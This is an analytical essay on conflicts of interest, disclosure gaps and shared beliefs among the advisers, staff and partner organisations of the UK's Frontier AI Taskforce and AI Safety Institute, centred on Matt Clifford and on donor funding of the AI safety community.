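DSIT doesn't give the dates of Clifford's investments, and he may have made some after 2023. Cross-holdings like these are common among people who fund start-ups in London, and neither Plural nor Phasecraft trains frontier models. The cross-holdings matter mainly because an external advisory board should be able to tell the chair that he is wrong. A vice-chair with some of his savings in the chair's fund may still say so, but he has a reason to stay on good terms with the chair.

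Both men also owned shares in Faculty, which sells AI services to government. On 5 September 2023, two days before Hogarth announced the advisory board, DSIT concluded a £487,325 contract with Faculty for the Taskforce. DSIT held no competition and said in the contract notice, *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), that for technical reasons only Faculty could supply the services.

The notice does not mention Clifford, and DSIT has not published when he acquired his Faculty shares, so there is no evidence that he influenced the award or gained from it. A published recusal like Hogarth's would still have been useful, but DSIT has published none from Clifford for 2023.

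### Disclosure from 2023 to 2025

During the summit preparations, the public could find out what jobs Clifford held, but no public DSIT register listed what he owned. Munby described only Hogarth's case in her October 2023 letter to the Lords committee.

The first official list of Clifford's interests appeared on 10 October 2024, more than eleven months after the summit. In July 2024 the Labour government had asked him to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth through AI. In September someone made a freedom of information request about people who held both Faculty shares and positions in DSIT or its agencies. DSIT published Clifford's list on the day it replied to the request. DSIT's *Response* (2024) withheld the value of his holdings as personal data. The department had no count of the conflicts it had identified, but said that the Permanent Secretary had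 agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations" for his work on the plan.

Democracy for Sale, an investigative newsletter, counted direct shareholdings in 43 companies on the list, and in January 2025 it reported several omissions. The most prominent was Clifford's seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI. He had joined the board in June 2024, a month before he began work on the action plan. Clifford told the newsletter that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no meetings and that he had given no advice on any AI company. Hakluyt Capital said he had stepped down the previous week, as the newsletter began asking about the role.

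Democracy for Sale's headline, *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment fund*, is unfair to Clifford. The newsletter itself understood that he had told DSIT about the role and that the department had left it out. ARIA had listed the role in its public register by July 2024, and still included it when it updated the register on 10 October, the day DSIT published its list without Hakluyt Capital. The failure was therefore DSIT's, and quite a basic one, since an official could have found the missing entry on ARIA's website.

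The February 2025 version of DSIT's list includes Clifford's unpaid directorship of Accurx, which sells messaging and appointment software to the NHS, but it also omits his stake in the company. Entrepreneur First held about 12 per cent of Accurx for Clifford and a group of other investors, and Accurx had earned at least £27 million from the NHS in four years. Clifford said he had never worked on any health policy that touched on the company's business.

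The largest gap was Entrepreneur First's portfolio. Democracy for Sale understood that DSIT had withheld it as commercially sensitive. In March 2025 the newsletter obtained the list under freedom of information law and reported in *Revealed* that the firm had stakes in 449 technology companies. George Havenhand of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption said that withholding hundreds of declared interests raised "serious questions" about whether DSIT was managing the conflicts robustly.

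The number of companies is less worrying than it sounds. Entrepreneur First makes small investments in very young companies, many of which presumably fail, and a long list is to be expected after more than a decade. The count also doesn't show how much money Clifford might make from any of them. The names are more useful, because outsiders can use them to check whether a policy he recommended would help a company he partly owned. At least eight of the companies were involved in the Startup Coalition, an industry group whose board included Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer. The coalition lobbied for the government's plan to exempt AI developers from parts of copyright law. That plan was still undecided while Clifford was advising the Prime Minister in 2025, though it had little to do with the Bletchley summit.

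The government consistently replied that Clifford had declared his interests and that officials had dealt with them. Clark (2025), in *Matt Clifford*, gave this answer to Parliament as a DSIT minister on 21 January, adding that the department had published the mitigations. A DSIT spokesperson told the newsletter Democracy for Sale that he had declared all relevant outside interests "in full". Clifford said that it was crucial to manage any conflict carefully and that he believed DSIT's measures did so. These replies may be true, but they don't address the newsletter's main complaint, which was that the public could not see the interests. Neither DSIT nor Clifford had responded to its March report when it appeared.

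Even the published entries were not entirely reliable. In February 2025 DSIT still described Clifford as chief executive of Entrepreneur First's operating company. He had announced in December 2023 that his co-founder, Alice Bentinck, would replace him as the firm's chief executive, according to UKTN's *Matt Clifford steps down as Entrepreneur First CEO to focus on AI* (2023).

### Detailed conditions in 2025, none published for 2023

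On 13 January 2025 Keir Starmer made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid position, to help carry out the action plan. DSIT published fifteen conditions for this role. They applied to companies whose main business was building AI applications, models or safety tools, providing computing infrastructure or developing digital skills. The conditions with most bearing on his second job were these:

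- He could take no new outside work without the Permanent Secretary's agreement.
- He had to stay out of discussions and decisions on matters in which he had a financial interest, and out of all public sector procurement decisions.
- He could make no new investments in companies within scope, and could not change the size of his existing holdings in them without written permission.
- He had to stay out of all Entrepreneur First's investment decisions, and could not give investment advice to the firm or advise its companies within scope, until ten weeks after the appointment ended.
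- Entrepreneur First itself could not invest in any company within scope that he had advised or coached since his appointment.
- He could not share confidential information with anyone he was coaching or advising.

These restrictions suit a second job much better than a sale of shares would. The ten-week rule and the ban on coached companies directly address the risk that an investor knows something his competitors don't. The Permanent Secretary could release Clifford from them early, but only by confirming in writing that Clifford had no commercially valuable confidential information about government policy in the relevant field.

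The conditions were looser for Clifford's existing holdings. Faculty was the only one he had to try to sell, and DSIT recorded the sale as complete on 24 February 2025. He could sell for no more than the price when he signed the agreement, whereas Hogarth had to accept the June 2023 price. If Clifford already owned Faculty shares during the summit, he could keep any gain between then and the 2025 agreement.

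DSIT has published no conditions for Clifford's 2023 role as summit representative. Its list of his interests includes the summit appointment, but every condition in it relates to his 2025 position. The fact that the summit job had ended does not by itself explain the omission, since DSIT's equivalent document for Hogarth covers his terms from 2023.

There may have been conditions that DSIT kept private. Munby gave an assurance that normal conflict procedures applied to the Taskforce, whose advisory board Clifford had joined by then, but she did not mention the summit team. The freedom of information request of September 2024 covered only Clifford's roles at the Institute and on the action plan.

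The government could argue that the 2023 job needed less detailed conflict-of-interest rules because it lasted about three months, it was about safety, and Clifford was on leave. The 2025 job was about expanding the industry he invested in. Between the two jobs, in the terms of reference for the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), ministers promised only that officials would work with him to identify and address conflicts. The rules seem to have become more detailed as his work moved closer to his business.

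That argument is weakest for the weeks after the summit. A ten-week restriction from his last day, 10 November 2023, would have lasted until mid-January 2024. In early December Clifford announced that he would work full-time on AI at Entrepreneur First and looked forward to finding and supporting founders in the field. He had just spent three months in talks with nearly every leading developer, including talks about access to models that nobody outside the companies had seen. DSIT has published nothing that required him to keep what he learned to himself or to stay out of investment decisions that winter, though he may well have done both.

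Clifford gave up the adviser's job at the end of July 2025, about five months before his term was due to end. UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister's AI advisor* (2025) reported that he wanted to spend more time with his family. Days before he left, he was still vice-chair of the Institute's advisory board, chair of ARIA and a director of Entrepreneurs First, according to ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025).

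### Jonathan Black, the other representative

Jonathan Black had the same title as Clifford in 2023 but far fewer competing interests. Clifford told MPs that Black had also come to the summit from outside the department, but Black held an Oxford fellowship and had no shareholders to satisfy. He would return to working for the government when his leave from the civil service ended, so his career interests largely matched his summit duties. Like any official, he had an interest in the summit looking like a success, but not in the fortunes of a particular group of companies.

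However, another representative with Jonathan Black's background would not have done Clifford's job as well. Black knew how governments negotiate, while Clifford knew the AI business and the people who ran its companies. A government that wants this knowledge will often have to get it from someone with commercial ties. Having two representatives offered a way to limit the risk from those ties, because Black could have handled anything that involved Entrepreneur First's investors or companies. The government has not said whether they divided the work this way.

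## Former employees of AI companies on the staff and advisory board

The Taskforce recruited some researchers who had worked for AI companies. By August 2025, a former governance lead at OpenAI was advising the Prime Minister on AI, and the Institute's chief scientist had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The inward revolving door is the movement of people from companies into the public bodies that oversee them. It is the reverse of what critics of the revolving door often have in mind, which is officials leaving for jobs in industry. The term fits the Taskforce and the Institute only loosely, because they tested the companies' models but did not regulate the companies.

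### Past employment, secondment and retained shares

A former employee no longer takes pay or instructions from the company, but may keep friendships and habits of thought from the job, and may still have a contractual duty to keep the company's secrets. A department can only address these ties by keeping the person away from certain decisions or having colleagues check their work.

A secondee still works for the company and expects to go back, so the company may decide their next promotion. It may also keep paying their salary. The Lords committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI*, mentioned press reports of a similar arrangement in the United States, where large technology companies were funding the salaries of congressional staff working on AI policy.

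The Frontier AI Taskforce announced two secondees in its first progress report, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang. They came from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they had co-founded to develop new ways of governing technology, and were to help design tests of AI's social effects. Neither of the Taskforce's two progress reports mentions a secondee from an AI developer.

AI companies often pay employees partly in shares, and people who leave can usually keep the shares they have already earned. A researcher who keeps them will profit if the former employer does well, as Hogarth would have if he had kept his Anthropic stake. A former Google DeepMind employee can sell easily, because the shares would normally be in Google's listed parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI was privately owned in 2023, so a former employee might have had to wait until the company allowed a sale.

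### Who had worked where

Paul Christiano, a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, had worked at OpenAI on a team that tried to make models do what people intend. ARC Evals, the evaluation team at his non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release and was one of the Taskforce's first partners. His job at the Center therefore probably gave him a more direct interest in the Taskforce's decisions than his old job at OpenAI did.

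Jade Leung joined the staff from OpenAI in October 2023. She has a doctorate in AI governance from Oxford. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, describes her as a co-founder (*Jade Leung*), and she spent almost three years there as head of research and partnerships (UKTN, 2025). She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, first as a governance and policy adviser and later as governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

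Of the former company employees the Taskforce named, Leung had held the job closest to government policy. The Taskforce said in its second progress report that her work at OpenAI had focused on the regulation of frontier AI, international governance and safety protocols for future models. She had become the Institute's chief technology officer by May 2024. Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser in August 2025, and she became the Institute's vice-chair in September 2026.

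Heidy Khlaaf worked for Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and was not on the Taskforce's staff. She led the firm's work with the Taskforce on the risks that advanced AI poses to computer security. While at OpenAI, she had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code. She specialised in checking software for systems in which a failure could kill people, a field whose standards are much older than AI's.

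The Taskforce also said in September 2023 that its team included researchers with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor. It did not name these researchers or say how many there were. The other three organisations it listed were Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all part of the AI safety community.

Geoffrey Irving joined after the Taskforce had become the Institute. Hogarth (2024) announced him as a research director on 5 February 2024 in the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*. Irving had co-led a team at Google Brain that trained neural networks to prove theorems, then led a safety team at OpenAI and another at Google DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human judge can spot errors in reasoning too hard to check directly.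 Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted whether the Taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

The academics' careers were not always separate from the AI companies. Yarin Gal kept his Oxford post while serving as research director. David Krueger, who led a deep learning and alignment group at Cambridge, helped for about six months and then returned to academia and AI safety advocacy. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who became a research director alongside Irving, had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. Neither a university post nor a past job at an AI company is therefore enough to establish how independent someone was of the companies.

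### From three years of experience to 168

| Date | Combined frontier AI experience | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 |
| September 2023 | Over 50 years | 10 |
| October 2023 | 150 years | Not given |
| January 2024 (headcount from early February) | 168 years | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 |
| June 2026 | Not given | Over 100 technical staff |

The September headcount comes from Hogarth's evidence to the Lords on 12 September, when he said that ten people with frontier expertise had joined, from PhD level to professor. If both September figures cover the same people, they had about five years' experience each, compared with about seven in early 2024. The government had gained a serious technical team within eight months, which is unusually fast for the civil service.

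The totals are less useful for judging how close the team was to the companies, because a year at Oxford counts the same as a year at OpenAI. The Taskforce never published a breakdown by employer, defined "frontier AI" experience, or explained whether someone who kept a university job counted in full. One experienced person can also change the total considerably. Irving had worked in machine learning for eight years, so if the January figure included him, he accounted for almost half of the increase since October.

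The measure also excludes other kinds of knowledge. Baroness Harding of Winscombe told Hogarth at the hearing that he seemed to be building a "single-discipline" taskforce, and noted that the advisory board had no ethicist. Hogarth replied that he was bringing in national security experts first because those risks were the most urgent, and that the board would grow. In October the Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a machine learning ethics and accountability team at Twitter, to work on social harms. By February she had stepped back from the research director's post, partly to focus on other projects, and Summerfield took charge of research on societal impacts.

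The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave only a headcount. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute described its technical staff as coming from industry, universities and non-profits, but still did not say what proportion came from each.

### Scarce skills and company pay

Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that the people he wanted were among the hardest in the world to hire, because private employers were offering them ten times as much to stay. He had so far spent the Taskforce's money mainly on recruiting researchers from universities and AI companies. He said that to find out whether a model could help with cyber-attacks, the government needed people who knew how to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) and extend what it could do.

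In the second progress report he wrote that prestige and the chance to learn also drew researchers to the companies, and that the Taskforce couldn't compete on pay but could "compete on mission". People who accepted such a large pay cut were probably more worried than the average AI researcher about the risks the Taskforce studied, so the low pay may have affected which beliefs were common among the staff as well as where they had worked.

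Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who gave evidence beside Hogarth, disputed how scarce the expertise was. Lawrence said he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth talked about a lack of expertise in government, because he had himself advised government for seven years while working at the frontier of the technology. He also mentioned £30 million of public money for a new research hub on responsible AI, which had received far less attention than the Taskforce. (Lawrence had previously worked at Amazon, and his chair at Cambridge is named after DeepMind.)

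Hogarth's argument is more convincing for jobs that required hands-on work with the largest models than for posts in governance. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the same hearing that most cutting-edge work took place in industry labs with budgets for staff and computing that the public sector could not match. But universities had been studying AI policy for years, and Leung learned the subject at Oxford before she worked for OpenAI, where she also learned how a developer makes decisions about safety.

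In late 2023 the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the Lords committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that regulators should have more freedom over pay and easier ways to arrange secondments to and from the industries they regulate. Baroness Stowell objected that this risked regulatory capture. McLean did not deny the risk, but thought the need for qualified people was great enough that government should find ways to manage it.

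The committee's report later cited both Hogarth and McLean for the view that government needed closer links with industry, "including staff exchanges". In the answer it cited, Hogarth had talked only about recruitment. McLean had proposed the exchanges, but she was talking about regulators, and the Taskforce was not a regulator. The difference matters because a secondee, unlike a recruit, will return to the company.

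### How a past job could affect a researcher's decisions

Loyalty is the most obvious risk. A researcher who tests a model built by former colleagues may accept their explanation of a worrying result more readily than a stranger's, or may feel awkward about reporting a failure. Even a fair-minded researcher who learned to test models at a company may treat its methods as normal and look for the dangers its safety team has already considered, which would help the company.

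The hope of returning to industry could also influence a researcher, especially because salaries there are ten times higher. A government researcher might impress a future employer by being easy to deal with. But developers also employ people to find flaws in their models, so a researcher might instead impress them by discovering a serious problem that everyone else had missed. Academics who have never worked for a developer may hope for a job at one too, and some officials and advisers did later move to AI companies.

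Retained shares have a simpler effect, because their owner gains whenever the company's value rises. Even a modest holding in a fast-growing developer could be worth more than several years' pay for a researcher on a government salary.

Former employees also know things a company would prefer a tester not to know. They can judge whether a request would really take engineers a month, and they know which safety checks people tend to skip before a release. A duty of confidentiality might stop them from repeating particular secrets, but they can still use their general experience. Irving had worked for two competing developers, so loyalty to one would have done little to help the other.

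People may also leave a company because they disagree with it. The progress reports don't explain why Leung or Irving left, but Leung said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that pivotal decisions about AI needed a public-interest body "genuinely representing people", and that only governments had the legitimacy to make them. But a former employee could believe in government testing without opposing OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose chief executives, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, had both publicly welcomed the Institute.

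Research on other industries suggests that investors expect companies to benefit when their employees move into government. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) examined Senate-confirmed appointments to the US Defense Department under six administrations. When the government announced an appointee from a company, that company's shares tended to rise more than the wider market's movements would predict. The study found a larger effect for the most senior posts and no such effect for close competitors.

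The study measured what investors expected, so it doesn't show that the appointees favoured their old employers. The Defense Department also buys huge amounts of equipment from arms manufacturers, whereas the Taskforce tested developers' models and had no power to approve or block them. An appointment to the Taskforce was therefore probably worth much less to a developer than a Pentagon appointment is to an arms manufacturer.

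The Institute's results are mixed evidence, because some were unflattering to the companies and others were not. In April 2024 it tested several publicly available models and reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. Later, British and American testers found that people could routinely get round the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude. But the Institute's test of Google's Gemini Ultra before its release found no significant new risks, according to two people who spoke to TIME.

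Gemini Ultra came from a company that had employed Irving, but the result may simply mean that the model had no such risks. TIME reported that the Institute often keeps its results private, so outsiders can't compare how it treats its staff's former employers with how it treats other developers. Irving told the magazine that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs". He attributed this to the voluntary system, under which the Institute needs the companies' cooperation, so a career civil servant in his job would have the same reason to be careful.

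### What researchers had to declare

DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest applied to researchers as well as to the chair. The government described the procedure in its May 2024 response to the Lords committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*. Everyone joining the Institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts of interest, and officials would deal with them through a process agreed by DSIT's Permanent Secretary.

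The government did not say in the quoted passage whether researchers had to sell shares in developers or whether they could test a former employer's models. It could easily have stated both rules without revealing anything about individuals.

Stowell replied the same day that the government's safeguards had to "go beyond declaring interests". Declarations list shares and second jobs, but they do little about a team whose members all learned their methods in the same few places.

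The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote in her answer of 16 May that the government had brought in technical expertise "without compromising our impartiality". She presented the researchers' experience at leading AI companies as a strength and did not describe any further checks on the staff.

Researchers declared their interests to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which did not publish the declarations. The registers that DSIT (2024) began publishing that October cover board and committee members and people whom ministers appoint directly to advisory roles, but not ordinary staff. The public can therefore read about Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic shares, but not about any holdings of the people who ran the tests.

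The gap is more noticeable because Leung also succeeded Clifford as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. When Clifford held the post, DSIT published a list of his interests and fifteen conditions. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) said she would report to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary and divide her time between Downing Street and the Institute. It did not mention her interests, and no equivalent list for her appears to be public. The government may have thought one unnecessary because she was already on its staff, whereas Clifford ran an investment firm.

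Another government AI unit has since published more. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) concerns the unit's new managing partner, a civil servant chosen without ministers' involvement. A senior official's declaration can therefore be published even if the official is a civil servant. Publishing declarations for more than 100 technical staff, many of whom could earn far more elsewhere, would be excessive, but the Institute could publish how many had declared shares in developers and how many had sold them.

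Without published figures, nobody outside government can tell how many of the former AI company employees kept shares in those companies. No public record shows whether Leung or Irving kept a stake in a former employer, and the Taskforce's progress reports don't mention whether Christiano did. They may have sold their shares before they started, or never had any.

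## Shared beliefs: the AI safety community and effective altruism

Several of the Taskforce's advisers and partners believed that advanced AI could kill huge numbers of people or end humanity. Some leaders of AI developers said the same. In October 2023 The Citizens argued that the summit would focus on distant catastrophe instead of the harm AI was already doing because of the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism.

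### Why conflict rules don't cover beliefs

Intellectual influence is the effect of someone's ideas on what officials worry about and which remedies they consider. It needs no payment or promise, and good advice works the same way. In 2023, for example, GovAI surveyed experts from industry, civil society and universities about how developers should manage risks. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, the results went to many policymakers in Britain and the EU. An official who read them might have come to see a particular safety measure as normal, and no declaration form would have recorded the change.

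DSIT's rules cover private interests. People who think AI may cause extinction can't sell that belief as they could sell shares, and they could hardly stand aside from every decision it affects, because that would include most of what an AI safety body does. Rules against strong opinions would also exclude people who are sure the risk is nonsense. The usual protection against a shared mistake is to appoint people who disagree and let outsiders check the evidence. Outsiders had checked little of the Taskforce's evidence by the time of the summit.

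Research grants are a borderline case. A professor whose laboratory relies on a donor has a financial reason to keep the donor's approval, and a declaration form could record that. Open Philanthropy, for example, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $2.4 million to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute. The foundation's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) sets out the terms. Bengio could choose his own safety projects, but the foundation would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on research it did not find promising. Most funders would do the same, but the condition gave Bengio a reason to stay fairly close to the foundation's views.

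### The 11 partner organisations

By the end of October 2023 the Taskforce had 11 partners, listed in an announcement by OpenMined, which was one of them. Several relied on donors who wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has assessors recommend grants, which wealthy donors pay for. Nearly all of its money in 2022 and 2023 came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. ARC Evals received a further $1.4 million, according to Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023). RAND received $25 million from Open Philanthropy, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*.

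| Partner | Task | Background and safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assess risks from models slightly beyond the best then available | Evaluation team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center; had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic; $4.6 million in 2023 |
| Redwood Research | Contribute to the same assessment | AI safety non-profit; $2.4 million from Tallinn in 2022 and 2023 |
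| RAND | Contribute to the same assessment | Long-established American policy research institute; reported $25 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | Bring in the wider scientific community | AI safety non-profit; $0.9 million from Tallinn in 2023 |
| Apollo Research | Study how people might lose control of AI systems | AI safety organisation that tests whether models deceive; $0.6 million from Tallinn in 2023 |
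| Collective Intelligence Project | Help design tests of AI's social effects | Non-profit working on the governance of technology; $0.3 million from Tallinn in 2023 |
| Trail of Bits | Study risks to computer security | Cybersecurity firm |
| Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific | Study how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields, and risks around existing safeguards | An AI testing company, an AI contractor and a biosecurity consultancy |
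| OpenMined | Build technical infrastructure for safety research across governments and research organisations | Non-profit that makes open-source software |

(Some of the 2023 grants may have come after the partnerships began. Apollo's, for example, was in the fund's second round of that year.)

Four of the 11 organisations clearly belonged to the AI safety community: ARC Evals, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo. RAND and the Collective Intelligence Project had taken money from the same donors but did a lot of other work. The other five came from fields such as cybersecurity and defence. Advai, for instance, had grown out of Ministry of Defence contracts, according to Carruthers's *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023) explains that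 the contracts with Advai, Faculty and Gryphon were to examine questions about specialised skills and safeguards. Vigilance Security Magazine reported that the findings would inform roundtables with companies, governments and civil society.

The list is too varied to show that one movement ran the Taskforce's research. But the safety community had most of the work on extreme risks from AI itself, and only the Collective Intelligence Project focused mainly on social effects.

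This community also had financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Tallinn had led its $124 million funding round and that Moskovitz had taken part. Both men's money also went to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team tested Anthropic's models. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $265,000 and later $1.25 million. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* describes the second grant as general support over two years. The grants gave the centre no share of Anthropic's profits, but a tester that relies for income on people who own part of the company it tests has at least a perceived conflict of interest. The Citizens didn't mention this tie in its briefing, though it is closer than several of the ties to developers that it listed.

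The AI Security Institute has since accepted developers' money for research of this kind. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control, has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute also names Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as partners in the fund.

### The Citizens' charges against four people

The Citizens asked why Christiano, Matt Clifford, Bengio and David Krueger, given their connections, had joined a body "responsible for AI oversight". But the Taskforce was not a regulator, and all of them except Clifford were only advisers. BusinessCloud described Krueger's role as "consultative".

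Christiano and Bengio also reviewed the government's discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Other reviewers included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The paper states that the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration". Advisers can still have a lot of influence, especially over a new team in a hurry, but The Citizens needed to show that someone had followed their advice. Byline Times, which published the findings, said that members' backgrounds suggested the Taskforce "may make decisions" against the public interest, but it did not identify any such decision.

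The case against Christiano rested on his old job at OpenAI and his links to effective altruism. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens took these facts from Open Philanthropy's published disclosure. Karnofsky later advised the Alignment Research Center. Christiano was also a director of Ought, a non-profit that received $5 million from a fund connected to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

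The Citizens inferred from these links that Christiano's friends and funders might have helped him get onto the board. He was also one of the best-known researchers in his field, which is enough to explain his appointment. The FTX money has no apparent bearing on the Taskforce. A more serious problem is that the Taskforce announced Christiano as an adviser and his centre's evaluation team as a partner on the same day. The Taskforce did not say in its report whether he had helped choose the team. The Citizens noted the partnership but presented it mainly as evidence of his ties to effective altruism.

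Clifford was the only one of the four with real authority to negotiate, so the charge that he could affect the summit was fair. He also had a documented tie to DeepMind, because two of its founders were among his investors. The Citizens also raised controversies that had little to do with him: DeepMind's use of 1.6 million people's data to train an app, Demis Hassabis's attendance at a meeting of the government's COVID-19 advisers, and the role of Boris Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings in creating ARIA. None of these shows that Clifford favoured DeepMind in 2023. The Citizens did not accuse him of belonging to the effective altruism movement.

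In Bengio's case, the money came from Google, which gave Mila, a large research institute, $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and $1.5 million in 2022, a total of $10 million. The money went to the institute, not to Bengio personally. The Citizens asked why the funding had not been "a factor of contention", but did not name anything Google wanted from the Taskforce that Bengio had supported.

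Bengio's personal interest was in ServiceNow, an American software firm. In 2020 it bought Element AI, a company he had co-founded, for $230 million and agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including him. He was still a research adviser to ServiceNow in 2023, and the firm had customers across the British government. He should have declared this, and may well have done so. But the Taskforce was testing frontier models, not buying office software, and one of the contracts The Citizens cited was with a different company that installs ServiceNow's products.

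The Citizens said less about donors who agreed with Bengio, though their money is more relevant than Google's to how beliefs spread. Open Philanthropy gave Mila a $2.4 million grant, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal. The foundation said it had found "significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and ours". Open Philanthropy later gave Mila another $2 million, and Tallinn gave it $4 million in 2024, after Bengio had joined the Taskforce's board.

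The clearest mistake in the briefing concerns Krueger's grants. The Citizens listed five, worth $2.34 million, and wrote that he had "received significant funding" from effective altruist bodies. Byline Times turned this into the claim that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million.

| Funder | The Citizens' figure | Funders' records |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $880,000 | $1 million in 2021 for his research group, through Cambridge in America, a charity |
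| Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | $250,000 over four years, through the same charity, for his research at the university |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 | $200,000 in 2021 for his group's computing equipment |
| Open Philanthropy | $1 million | On a list of recipients in a funding round; no individual amount |
| EA Foundation Fund | $10,000 | Not established |

At least $1.45 million therefore paid for Krueger's research group. Open Philanthropy named the University of Cambridge as the beneficiary of its $250,000. According to ARM Fund's *David Krueger*, the equipment grant was made because his laboratory had fewer than two graphics processors per member. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists him without a separate amount. The Citizens also missed $140,050 that Open Philanthropy gave another organisation for its collaboration with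 Krueger, so its total may even have been too low. Grants like these help a professor's career because they pay for students and equipment, but he can't spend them on himself.

Krueger's beliefs probably did not come from the money. He wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that he entered AI because he worried about its effects on society, particularly existential risk. A commenter in the online discussion *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* credited him with a significant role in getting Bengio, his teacher, more interested in safety. Krueger also wrote a paper with Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was DSIT's only frontier AI researcher when Ian Hogarth arrived. Rajkumar was one of 22 authors listed by CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so the paper is only slight evidence that he and Krueger were close, but it suggests that few people worked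 on the subject.

The Citizens' most useful question was how the government had chosen these people and what interests they had declared. DSIT did not answer when asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI or what its conflict-of-interest policy meant in practice.

### The diversion argument

The Citizens and several other critics argued that talk of extinction serves large technology companies. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

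1. Ministers and officials can deal with only a few problems at a time.
2. The more attention they give to extinction, the less they give to harms that AI companies are causing now, such as biased decisions and disinformation.
3. Large companies can afford rules designed for extreme risks more easily than their smaller rivals can.
4. Talk of extinction therefore benefits large companies, whether or not the people doing the talking intend it.

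The Citizens also claimed that large companies promoted a "doomist" outlook because they stood to gain from it. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised by the Center for AI Safety, which soon became a Taskforce partner. But they may have signed it because they believed it, and the argument above holds equally well if they did.

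The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, made the case more carefully in 2025, arguing that concern about existential risk had "often eclipsed" a long list of existing harms. It said this concern had also brought governments closer to the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. It cited Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, who said in a London speech during the Bletchley summit that the harms AI was already causing could also "feel existential" to the people affected.

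Donors' spending gives the argument some support. In 2024 Tallinn gave $75,000 to ACM FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in computing, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's smaller grants programme. Mila received $4 million from the same programme that year. Tallinn was willing to fund work on present harms, but the amounts show that it was a lower priority for him.

The second step of the critics' argument is the weakest. They did not show that the government would have done more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction, and public concern about one AI risk may make ministers more willing to act on others.

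### The movement argument

Other critics thought the companies were not the main beneficiaries. According to them, a small movement captured policy for its own ends:

1. A small network of people believes that AI could end humanity, and has very rich donors.
2. The donors paid for many of the researchers and organisations that governments turned to when they needed experts.
3. The network's priorities differ from those of the public.
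4. Government policy therefore came to serve the movement's priorities instead of the public's.

Orlowski (2023), in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, made the charge in its bluntest form: "The weirdos have captured Westminster." His best evidence was that the National AI Strategy of September 2021 had dealt with existential risk in three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages. Two years later, the subject had its own summit. But ChatGPT had appeared in between, and it persuaded many people with no connection to effective altruism that AI was moving faster than they had expected. (Whether the advisers changed policy is a separate question from whether they held these beliefs.)

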